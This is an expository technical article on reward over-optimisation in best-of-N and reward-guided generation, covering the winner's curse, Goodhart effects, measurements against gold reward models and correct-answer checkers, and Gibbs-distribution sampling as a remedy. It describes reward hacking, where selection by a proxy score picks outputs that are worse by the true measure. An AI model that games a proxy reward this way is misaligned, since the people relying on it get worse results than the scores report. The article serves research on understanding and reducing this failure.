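# Reward over-optimisation in reward-guided generation, and sampling from a Gibbs distribution as a remedy

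## Generating outputs and scoring them with a reward

A generative model is a program fitted to a large collection of examples to produce new ones of the same kind, such as paragraphs of text, photographs or protein sequences. Reward-guided generation scores the model's outputs and favours those that score well. People use it because they often want something other than a faithful imitation of the training data. A chemist with a model of plausible molecules wants the few that bind to a particular protein, and a chatbot company wants helpful replies rather than typical internet text. The score is rarely a perfect measure of the quality people want, and selecting strongly for it can make the outputs worse, a failure known as over-optimisation or reward hacking. One proposed remedy is to sample from a Gibbs distribution, which keeps each output's original probability as a factor, instead of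 searching for the highest score.

### The base model

The base model is the generative model before any steering. It defines a probability distribution p over outputs, where p(x) is the probability that a single run produces x.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual kind as one that generates from left to right and predicts each token from all the tokens before it. At every step, the network assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The program draws one, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole reply, p(x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a reply has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, then p(x) is 0.01. Even an ordinary reply of several hundred tokens therefore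 has a very small p(x). All these probabilities also depend on the user's prompt, which the notation here leaves out.

Most image generators are diffusion models, which work by removing noise. The tutorial *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. Training repeatedly adds a little random noise to a real image until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to predict the clean image from the noisy one. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts a clean image, and the program moves part of the way towards that prediction and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, until no noise is left. For proteins and DNA, which are strings of letters, a mask that hides letters can replace the noise, and the network fills the letters back in. According to *Are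 we really tilting?* (2026), diffusion models and the closely related flow models, which carry noise to data along a learned path, dominate image generation and molecular design.

Drawing a sample from a diffusion model is easy, but computing p(x) for a given image is hard, because many sequences of noisy images can end in that image and p(x) adds up the probabilities of all of them. A method that needs only samples from p will therefore work for both text and images.

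### The reward oracle

A reward oracle is a function r that assigns a numerical score r(x) to any output x. It is called an oracle because we can use it without knowing how it produces the score. *Design by adaptive sampling* (Brookes and Listgarten, 2018) requires only that the oracle map an input to an output. It may be a neural network whose training data the user has never seen, a rule handwritten by experts, a laboratory measurement, or labels from an online crowd.

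Some oracles are learned. The standard one for text is a reward model that developers fit to human comparisons: annotators see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better. The Bradley–Terry model then links scores to choices by

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

If two replies have equal scores, annotators should be equally likely to prefer either. If reply a scores 1 point higher, they should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95%. Training adjusts r to maximise the probability of the annotators' actual choices. The network is usually a language model with an added layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences, because the formula uses only differences between scores. A single score therefore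 has no meaning without another to compare it with.

Other oracles are fixed in advance. A checker may run a program against a set of tests, or compare the answer to a sum with the known result. For molecules, Uehara and colleagues mention docking scores, which use a physical simulation to estimate how well a molecule fits a protein, and QED, a formula for how closely a molecule resembles known drugs. In *Efficient Controllable Diffusion via Optimal Classifier Guidance*, Oertell, Sun and colleagues (2025) steered image models with a compression reward and with an aesthetic score. The aesthetic score is a borderline case, because it comes from a model trained on human ratings to predict how attractive a picture looks. It counts as fixed here because people who steer with it usually use an existing model without changing it.

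A fixed oracle can still be wrong. Docking programs trade accuracy for speed, and even a slow one only estimates what a laboratory would measure. Protein designers often score stability by pLDDT, the confidence value that the structure predictor AlphaFold2 assigns to its own prediction, but pLDDT is at best correlated with stability. We therefore distinguish the proxy reward, the score that the oracle computes, from the true reward, the quality that people want. The two may coincide when the oracle is an arithmetic checker, but they will not when it is a model of human taste. The symbol r always stands for the proxy.

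### Steering at inference time

Steering at inference time, when a trained model produces outputs, changes only which outputs or intermediate steps the program keeps, or how it computes the next step. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. Fine-tuning on the reward changes the weights through further training, usually reinforcement learning, until the model produces high-scoring outputs without steering. This requires a training run at the start, and Oertell and colleagues warn that it can overfit the reward. Steering instead requires extra computation for every request.

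The simplest way to steer is best-of-N:

1. Draw N outputs x₁, …, x_N independently from the base model p.
2. Query the oracle for their scores r(x₁), …, r(x_N).
3. Return the output with the highest score.

With a diffusion model, best-of-N chooses among finished candidates at the end of the denoising process, as *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) describes. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used best-of-N on summaries and called it "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training". *WebGPT* (2021) applied it to a language model that answers questions with the help of a web browser. Evaluators preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, and best-of-N also did better than reinforcement learning against the same reward model. Lambert says related techniques are common in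 the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on a query.

Best-of-N needs N full generations and N reward queries to produce one output. It can also only return outputs that the base model p has drawn. If p produces a good molecule once in a million runs, 64 runs will almost certainly not produce one.

The distribution that best-of-N samples from has an exact formula. Let F(x) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than x only if all N draws do, which has probability F(x)^N. Likewise, it scores strictly lower with probability F⁻(x)^N. If no two outputs share a score, best-of-N therefore returns x with probability F(x)^N − F⁻(x)^N, a formula that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*.

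*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outputs, which have base probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-N with N = 4 changes the probabilities to 0.32, 0.50 and 0.19 (they add to 1 before rounding), so the best output is nearly four times as likely as before. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 would give the same result, because best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards. The Gibbs distribution also depends on the size of the gaps between them.

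Throughout, p is the base model, r is the proxy reward, N is the number of draws, and β is the inverse temperature. In the Gibbs distribution, x has probability proportional to p(x) exp(β r(x)), so β sets the strength of the reward, which has no influence at β = 0. Notation differs between papers. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* writes a temperature λ, and Uehara and colleagues write α, both equal to 1/β. Oertell and colleagues write η for β, while Beirami and colleagues use β for what is 1/β here.

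### Three measures of distance from the base model

Steering replaces p with another distribution, q. Three measures of how far q is from p recur in the theory, and an example from Beirami and colleagues illustrates all three. The base model produces a good outcome (reward 1) or a bad one (reward 0), each with probability 0.5. Best-of-4 returns the bad outcome only if all four draws are bad, which has probability 1/16. So p is (0.5, 0.5) and q is (0.9375, 0.0625).

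The KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler, is the mean log-ratio of the two probabilities, taken under the first distribution:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)).

All logarithms are natural. In the example, KL(q‖p) is 0.9375 × log 1.875 + 0.0625 × log 0.125, or about 0.46. The order of the two distributions matters, since KL(p‖q) is 0.73. A small KL(q‖p) is the usual evidence that a steered model has kept the base model's abilities.

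The total variation distance between q and p is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Here that event is "the outcome is good", which has probability 0.9375 under q and 0.5 under p, so the distance is about 0.44. The distance always lies between 0 and 1, and swapping q and p doesn't change it.

The chi-square divergence of q from p is the mean of the squared probability ratio under p, minus one: Σ p(x) (q(x)/p(x))² − 1. In the example, this is 0.5 × 1.875² + 0.5 × 0.125² − 1, or about 0.77.

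Total variation distance, KL divergence and chi-square divergence can differ greatly when steering changes the probability of a rare output. Suppose the base model produces an output with probability 0.001 and steering raises this to 0.05. The total variation distance is only 0.049 and the KL divergence 0.15, but the chi-square divergence is 2.4 because it squares the fifty-fold increase. A guarantee in one measure may therefore imply little about another.

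### How far best-of-N can move

Whatever the oracle, best-of-N stays within a known distance of the base model:

KL(best-of-N ‖ p) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 4 the right-hand side is 0.64, and for N = 64 it is 3.17.

We can derive the formula by giving each output a rank u between 0 and 1 according to its score, so that u = 0.9 means the output scores better than 90% of draws. If no single output has noticeable probability, the rank of one draw is uniform, and the highest rank among N draws has density N u^(N−1). The KL divergence between this density and the uniform one is the mean of log(N u^(N−1)), which is log N plus (N − 1) times the mean of log u. Under this density the mean of log u is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

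When some outputs have noticeable probability, many ranks map to the same output. Merging outcomes in this way can never increase a KL divergence (the data processing inequality), so the formula gives an upper bound instead of an exact value. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives a proof of this type with exponential random variables in place of uniform ranks, and derives upper bounds for the other divergences using the same method.

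| Divergence from p | Upper bound for best-of-N | Two-outcome example, N = 4 | Bound, N = 4 | Bound, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | log N − (N−1)/N | 0.46 | 0.64 | 3.17 |
| Total variation | N^(−1/(N−1)) − N^(−N/(N−1)) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Chi-square | (N−1)²/(2N−1) | 0.77 | 1.29 | 31.25 |

Early papers treated the KL formula as an equality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* lists KL values for its best-of-N summaries that its table describes as "computed analytically" from the formula. Beirami and colleagues count it among six papers that make the same claim, and prove that the formula is only an upper bound. In their two-outcome example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. Their proof assumes finitely many outputs, each with its own score. Mroueh relaxes both conditions and shows that equality holds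 for continuous outputs if each has a distinct score and the score distribution has no gaps or lumps.

The old equality is wrong, but the error is negligible for long texts. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N−1)δ, or about 0.008 when N = 64 and δ is one in a million. For a multiple-choice question, where the top answer may have a probability of one half, the formula can overstate the divergence by much more. Plots of reward against KL that use the formula are therefore trustworthy for essays and summaries, but much less so for short answers.

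The bound also shows that best-of-N moves away from p slowly. Going from 4 to 64 draws raises the bound by only about 2.5, and a KL divergence of 10 would take at least about 60,000 draws. The bound does not depend on r, so it holds even for an oracle that assigns scores at random, and a small divergence is no evidence that the selected outputs are better.

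## How selecting by reward over-fits to the reward

Best-of-N raises the mean proxy reward with every extra draw, because the best of a larger batch scores higher on average. The true reward often rises for the first few draws and then falls, after which extra computation makes the outputs worse even as their proxy scores improve.

### The hacking threshold

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define this failure for any steering method with a single strength setting θ, provided that raising θ increases both the mean proxy reward and the KL divergence from the base model. Best-of-N meets this condition, with θ as the number of draws N. Reward hacking occurs if every setting above some value θ† gives a lower mean true reward than θ† does.

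They call the largest such value the hacking threshold, but this can't be literally right, because if the true reward keeps falling, every point on the way down has the same property. Their figures instead mark the smallest such value, which is the peak of the true reward. Over-optimisation is the regime beyond this peak.

The definition concerns averages, so a single bad output with a high score doesn't count as over-optimisation. A gap between the proxy reward and the true reward doesn't count either, even if it is growing, as long as the true reward is still rising.

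### The winner's curse

Khalaf and colleagues trace the failure to the winner's curse, an effect economists know from auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bidder wins. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay.

Best-of-N selects the output with the highest score, much as an auction selects the highest bid. Suppose that 64 replies are equally good and that the oracle's errors are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The oracle's score for any one reply is right on average, but best-of-N picks the reply with the largest error, and that reply's score is on average 2.3 points too high. With 4 replies the overestimate is about 1.0, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2. An oracle's accuracy on typical outputs is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the selected outputs.

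The curse makes the winner's score too high, but it doesn't by itself make the winner worse than an ordinary output. To see when it does, rank the outputs by proxy reward as before, so that u runs uniformly from 0 to 1, and let g(u) be the mean true reward of the outputs at rank u. The winner's rank has density N u^(N−1), so

mean true reward of best-of-N = ∫ g(u) N u^(N−1) du.

As N grows, the density concentrates near u = 1, and the true reward approaches the value of g at the top of the ranking. If g rises all the way to the top, increasing N always raises the true reward, however inaccurate the individual scores are. The true reward can decline as N grows only if g falls somewhere in the ranking.

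### Estimation error and omission

A learned oracle makes estimation errors, because developers fit it to a limited number of comparisons and some of the annotators' choices are mistaken. More and better comparisons shrink these errors. A fixed oracle may instead compute its score correctly but leave out something that people want. A docking score, for example, has no term for toxicity, and making the docking program more precise won't fix that omission.

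Learned oracles can also omit relevant features. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. The model may learn that this holds at any length, and selection will then favour answers far past the length at which adding more helps. Gao and colleagues liken this to Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's theoretical result that a proxy ignoring some relevant features can, under certain conditions, cause unlimited loss.

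Selecting by a reward that omits part of the true reward doesn't always lower the true reward. Suppose the true reward is a + b, and the oracle measures only a. Best-of-N raises the mean of a, and if b is unrelated to a, the mean of b doesn't change, so the mean true reward rises. It falls only if high values of a come with low values of b and the loss in b outweighs the gain in a, as might happen if the molecules that bind most tightly were also the most toxic.

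### Gaussian error does not cause a decline

Estimation error can be equally harmless. Let the true reward X and the error Z be independent Gaussians with mean 0, and let the proxy reward be X + Z. Gao and colleagues prove that the expected true reward of an output with proxy reward s is

E[X | X + Z = s] = s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

This is a straight line with a positive slope, so g increases everywhere and the expected true reward of best-of-N rises with N. If X and Z both have variance 1, the slope is 0.5. The best of 4 draws then has a mean proxy reward of 1.46 and a mean true reward of 0.73. For the best of 64, these means are 3.3 and 1.7. The overestimate and the true reward both more than double between 4 draws and 64. Even if the error had nine times the variance of the true reward, the slope would be 0.1 and the true reward would still rise, but more slowly.

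Halving every oracle score would remove the winner's curse here, since the halved score equals the expected true reward. Best-of-N would still return the same outputs, because halving doesn't change their order. So in this case the curse makes the winner's score too high but doesn't affect which output wins.

Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart, one of four types in a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues also prove an approximate version of the result for small bounded errors. The result depends on its assumptions about the errors. Heavy-tailed errors can make selection fail even under a limit on the KL divergence, and errors that vary more among bad outputs than among good ones can make g fall at the highest rewards.

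### A proxy that fails at the top

A simple example shows how little it takes to produce a decline. Let the true reward equal the proxy rank u for every output up to rank 0.95, and 0 for every output above it. The proxy is then perfect for 95% of outputs, and the remaining 5% are worthless outputs with the highest scores. The integral gives

mean true reward = ∫ from 0 to 0.95 of u × N u^(N−1) du = N/(N+1) × 0.95^(N+1).

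| N | Mean proxy rank | Chance that the winner is worthless | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 14 | 0.93 | 51% | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 64% | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 92% | 0.07 |

The factor N/(N+1) is the benefit of picking a higher-ranked output. It stays below 1, and most of the increase comes in the first few draws. The factor 0.95^(N+1) shrinks by 5% with every additional draw. Their product peaks at N = 4, the hacking threshold. From N = 14 onwards, best-of-N does worse than a single unselected draw.

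Over-optimisation can begin at a fairly small N even when worthless outputs are rare. If they make up a fraction δ of the base model's outputs, the formula becomes N/(N+1) × (1−δ)^(N+1), which peaks near N = 1/√δ. With one worthless output in a thousand, the peak comes at N = 31. A developer who inspected a hundred random outputs would probably see no worthless ones, yet over-optimisation would begin at a commonly used batch size.

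A small KL divergence does not rule out over-optimisation either. At N = 4 the divergence is at most 0.64, yet the true reward starts to fall soon after as N increases.

### One peak or several

Khalaf and colleagues claim that the true reward always follows a simple curve. Their Theorem 1 concerns a family of distributions over ranks with density p_θ(u), and has two conditions:

1. Raising θ shifts probability towards higher ranks in an orderly way. For θ₂ > θ₁, the ratio p_θ₂(u)/p_θ₁(u) strictly increases with u.
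2. The derivative of log p_θ(u) with respect to θ strictly increases with u.

Best-of-N satisfies both conditions. The ratio of its densities for N₂ and N₁ draws is (N₂/N₁) u^(N₂−N₁), and the derivative of its log-density with respect to N is 1/N + log u. By the theorem, the mean true reward therefore either is monotone in θ or has exactly one turning point, for any bounded and non-negative true reward.

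As selection by reward gets stronger, the true reward can follow one of four regimes. Under monotonic improvement, it rises throughout. Under reward hacking, it rises and then falls. Under reward grokking, it falls at first and later recovers. Under immediate decline, any selection lowers it.

As stated, the theorem is too general. The following counterexample is our own calculation. Let the true reward be 1 for ranks between 0.5 and 0.6 and between 0.97 and 0.98, and 0 everywhere else. The mean true reward of best-of-N is then

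0.6^N − 0.5^N + 0.98^N − 0.97^N.

The true reward from best-of-N is 0.110 at N = 1 and rises to 0.130 at N = 2. It falls to 0.080 at N = 8, rises again to 0.144 at N = 30, peaks at 0.150 near N = 40 and then falls towards 0. The curve has three turning points, although the true reward is bounded and non-negative and best-of-N meets both conditions.

The gap is in the last step of the proof. Khalaf and colleagues multiply the true reward by the derivative of log p_θ(u) and observe that the product changes sign at most once as u increases. They then invoke a theorem of Samuel Karlin, which says that averaging a function over densities of this type cannot create new sign changes. Karlin's theorem requires the function to stay fixed as θ varies, but this product depends on θ. The second version of the paper places no condition on the shape of the true reward that would close the gap.

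If g has at most one turning point, such as a rise followed by a fall, the mean true reward cannot have two peaks. Such a g crosses any fixed level c at most twice. Karlin's theorem applies to g(u) − c, which doesn't depend on θ, and the best-of-N densities satisfy the stronger ordering condition that two crossings require. The mean true reward therefore also crosses c at most twice, too few for two peaks. This narrower result covers the example with the cut-off at 0.95.

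Khalaf and colleagues also give a table for identifying the regime from the slope of the true reward at the lowest and highest ranks. The table is wrong for the 0.95 example. The slope there is 1 at the lowest rank and 0 at the highest, which the table classes as monotonic improvement, but the true reward falls after N = 4. The slopes at the two ends are not enough to determine the regime, because even the initial change as N increases from 1 depends on the true reward at every rank.

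Their method for tuning N relies on a single peak, so in the counterexample a search that started from small N could settle at N = 2 and miss the higher peak near 40. A true reward with two separate bands is artificial, though, and averages over many prompts tend to be smoother.

### Measurements with a reward model as the judge

Measuring over-optimisation requires the true reward for many outputs, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring reply as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons, then used each proxy for best-of-N sampling from a language model with 1.2 billion parameters.

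The proxy score kept rising with N, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

gold score = d (a − b d),

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the proxy (Gao and colleagues write α and β). They chose this form after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and then ran a new experiment up to N = 60,000, which it predicted well. That is stronger evidence than a curve drawn through points already known.

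In the formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the base model's level at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For best-of-N, the divergence grows only with log N, so the score falls slowly as N increases. A proxy whose gold score peaked at N = 32 would lose all of its gain only at about N = 60,000. The proxies in this experiment must therefore have been much less misleading than the one in the 0.95 example.

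Larger proxies had a smaller b and a higher peak. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. The language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Independent Gaussian error cannot make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the fall had another cause. They expect that selection pushes outputs beyond the range of the proxy's training data, where its scores no longer track quality. This explanation is plausible given the curves, but the experiment did not test it separately.

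They also trained the language model by reinforcement learning against the same proxies. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, and it over-optimised at a larger divergence. The amount of over-optimisation at a given divergence can therefore differ considerably between methods. An explicit penalty on the divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

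One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" They list the winning reply at several values of N:

| N | Winning reply | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
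| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-N selects the right answer at N = 10 but no longer does at larger N. The gold score rises, falls and rises again. Theorem 1 would exclude this pattern for average scores, but these are scores of single replies. The gold model, itself a proxy for human judgement, also wrongly scores the pothole above the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot capture over-optimisation caused by a mismatch between the labels and what people want.

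### How far more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the peak, the highest true reward that selection can reach, grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

Their theory treats the true rewards of possible replies as independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ. Two limits then apply to any method of selection. The KL divergence K sets the first. A standard inequality for KL divergences gives, for every t > 0,

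gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2,

and the choice t = √(2K)/σ turns the right-hand side into σ√(2K). Even a perfect oracle cannot beat this limit. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of 3.17, so the gain can be at most about 2.5σ, and the best of 64 Gaussian draws does in fact average 2.3σ above the mean.

The amount of comparison data sets a second limit on the gain. M comparisons include at most 2M different replies and give no information about any others, so a choice based on them can do no better than the best of those 2M. For Gaussian rewards with standard deviation σ, the best of m draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m) in expectation. The gain can therefore grow no faster than √(log M), even with unlimited selection.

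To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and measured the best-of-N peak on 128 new prompts with 8,192 replies each. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. When they added noise that flipped about a third of the labels, log M did slightly better than its square root. For the two larger proxies, the square root fitted better in the tests on noiseless labels.

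The experiment is thus stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the square root of log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. To use a much larger N safely, a developer would need far more data, which would still reduce only the estimation error. A gold reward model also cannot be used to measure anything it omits.

### Measurements with correct answers

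A checker can establish whether an answer to a mathematics or programming problem is correct, so the true reward can be measured directly. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used an existing collection of 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems come from the benchmarks MATH, MiniF2F, GSM8K and CodeContests. They scored the responses with six reward models and simulated best-of-N by repeatedly drawing N responses from each set of 10,000.

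Best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer drawn beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. Going from one draw to two helps if a correct answer outscores an incorrect one more than half the time. With many draws, the result depends instead on whether correct or incorrect answers are more common at extremely high scores.

Suppose the scores of correct answers are Gaussian with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of incorrect answers are Gaussian with μ_w and σ_w. The highest of N scores lies near μ + σ√(2 log N). The means dominate for small N, but the standard deviations eventually take over, because σ multiplies a term that keeps growing. If correct answers score higher on average (μ_c > μ_w) and incorrect answers vary more (σ_w > σ_c), accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The incorrect answers catch up at about

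N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

Every score here is Gaussian, but the scores of incorrect answers are more spread out than those of correct ones, so the earlier reassurance about Gaussian error no longer holds. Almost every answer at the very top of the ranking is incorrect.

Yano and colleagues report score statistics for six reward models in three settings. Correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18 combinations, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. Both conditions for an eventual decline held in 70.76% of individual cases.

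That percentage counts the cases in which accuracy would fall at some N if the scores were exactly Gaussian, but that N may be far too large to use in practice. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to grade-school problems, the means and variances reported for the smallest Skywork reward model give an N* of a few hundred. For Pythia-12B's answers to competition problems, the values for a larger Skywork model, with variances of 19 and 20, give an N* larger than the number of atoms in the Earth.

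The Gaussian assumption is rough. On the competition problems, the smallest Skywork model's scores for correct answers passed a test of Gaussian shape in 45% of cases, and its scores for incorrect answers passed in 23%. An error in the assumed shape matters most at the extremes, where the formula is used to find the turning point.

The measured accuracies are more telling. Yano and colleagues tabulate four of the reward models, first for all problems and then for a group that they label as hacking:

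| Reward model | All, N = 32 | All, N = 8,192 | Hacking group, N = 32 | Hacking group, N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Overall accuracy was still rising at 8,192 draws for all four, so a developer who watched only the average would not notice the over-optimisation on some problems. The falls in the hacking group show how severe the failure can be, but they don't measure how common it is, because a group chosen for its falling accuracy would show a fall by construction.

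If the best N differs between problems, any single N will be too high for some and too low for others. Yano and colleagues therefore tried stopping early on each problem separately. Their program fits two overlapping Gaussians to the scores seen so far, treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stops once N passes the estimated N*. This needs no correctness labels, but it can mislabel the Gaussians, since incorrect answers had the higher mean score in 11% of cases. With the smallest Skywork model and a limit of 8,192 draws, early stopping reduced computation by 28% without changing overall accuracy. In the hacking group it raised accuracy from 3.7% to 7.9%, half of what 32 draws achieved.

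## The Gibbs distribution anchored to the base model

As N grows, best-of-N returns only the highest-scoring outputs, even if the base model hardly ever produces them and they barely outscore the rest. A Gibbs distribution combines the reward with the base model's probabilities, so a rare output needs a correspondingly higher score to become likely. The inverse temperature β sets how much the reward counts.

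### Definition and limits

The Gibbs distribution gives output x the probability

p_β(x) = p(x) exp(β r(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x) exp(β r(x)).

The sum runs over every possible output. Dividing by Z, the normalising constant, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z is also the mean of exp(β r) over draws from the base model.

Suppose the base model produces two outputs with probability 1/2 each, and their rewards are 0 and 1. At β = 1 the numerators are 0.5 and 0.5e ≈ 1.359, so Z is 1.859. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of 0.269 and 0.731. The higher-reward output is now more likely, but the other still appears in more than a quarter of draws.

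Comparing two outputs removes Z from the formula:

p_β(x) / p_β(y) = (p(x) / p(y)) × exp(β (r(x) − r(y))).

Each extra point of reward multiplies the odds by e^β, which is about 2.7 at β = 1. If x is a million times rarer than y under the base model but scores one point higher, the two become equally likely at β = 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. Adding a constant to every score does not change the distribution, but doubling every score is equivalent to doubling β. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the oracle's scores.

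At β = 0 the exponential equals 1 and p_β is the base model. In the two-output example, the better output's probability rises to 0.88 at β = 2 and 0.993 at β = 5. As β tends to infinity, all the probability moves to the outputs with the highest reward, which keep the relative probabilities they have under p. Sampling with a large enough β is therefore effectively the same as maximising the reward, so it can protect against over-optimisation only if β is moderate.

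### Deriving it from a penalised reward

The exponential form follows from a simple objective. Choose the distribution q that maximises the mean reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

J(q) = E_q[r] − KL(q‖p)/β.

A small β makes the penalty heavy. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Write out the KL divergence and collect both terms in one sum: J(q) = (1/β) Σ q(x) log( p(x) exp(β r(x)) / q(x) ).
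2. Replace p(x) exp(β r(x)) with Z p_β(x), which is the definition of p_β rearranged.
3. Take Z out of the sum, which leaves J(q) = (log Z)/β − KL(q‖p_β)/β.

The term (log Z)/β doesn't depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So p_β is the unique maximiser, and any other q falls short of the maximum by KL(q‖p_β)/β.

The two-output example at β = 1 shows the trade-off:

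| Distribution | Probability of the better output | Mean reward | KL from p | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gibbs | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| Always the better output | 1 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 |

Always returning the better output has the highest mean reward, but with this penalty it does worse than leaving the base model alone.

The result is much older than generative models. Alquier's tutorial on the theory of randomised predictors, *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), credits the case of finitely many outputs to Solomon Kullback and the general case to Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. Their 1975 formula gives log Z as the maximum of E_q[βr] − KL(q‖p) over q. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) traces the principle to a theorem that Josiah Willard Gibbs published in 1902. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang et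 al., 2026) credits it to Imre Csiszár, who studied the geometry of KL divergence in 1975. The same proof is still in use, and *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) applies it to agents that search the web.

Reinforcement learning on a reward often trains the model to increase the same objective, J. *GIFT* (2026) accordingly takes the Gibbs distribution as the end point of such training for language models. Perfect training and perfect Gibbs sampling at inference time would produce the same distribution of outputs.

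### A budget in place of a penalty

A developer may prefer to set a limit on the KL divergence and look for the highest mean reward within it:

maximise E_q[r] subject to KL(q‖p) ≤ K.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* describes this as essentially an information projection, a standard problem in information theory. The solution is again a Gibbs distribution, with β chosen so that KL(p_β‖p) = K. To see why, take any q within the budget. Since p_β maximises J,

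E_q[r] − KL(q‖p)/β ≤ E_{p_β}[r] − K/β.

Moving the divergence to the right-hand side gives E_q[r] ≤ E_{p_β}[r] − (K − KL(q‖p))/β. The bracketed term is non-negative, so q cannot have a higher mean reward than p_β.

In the two-output example, a budget of 0.111 corresponds to β = 1. No finite β uses up a budget above log 2 (about 0.69), because always returning the better output fits within it. *S^3* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) states that the Gibbs distribution is the unique maximiser under a budget, but this holds only for budgets small enough to restrict the choice.

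Raising β raises the mean proxy reward unless all outputs of the base model have the same score. Differentiating log Z with respect to β gives the mean of r under p_β, and differentiating again gives its variance. The mean reward therefore grows at a rate equal to this variance, and the KL divergence grows at β times that rate. Once nearly all outputs have the top score, the variance is close to zero and increasing β further has hardly any effect.

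### The Bayesian reading

The Gibbs formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and then normalises. Here the base model p is the prior and exp(β r) is the likelihood. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) makes this precise with a yes-or-no event, roughly "this output is good", whose probability given x is exp(r(x)). Conditioning the base model on this event gives p_β with β = 1.

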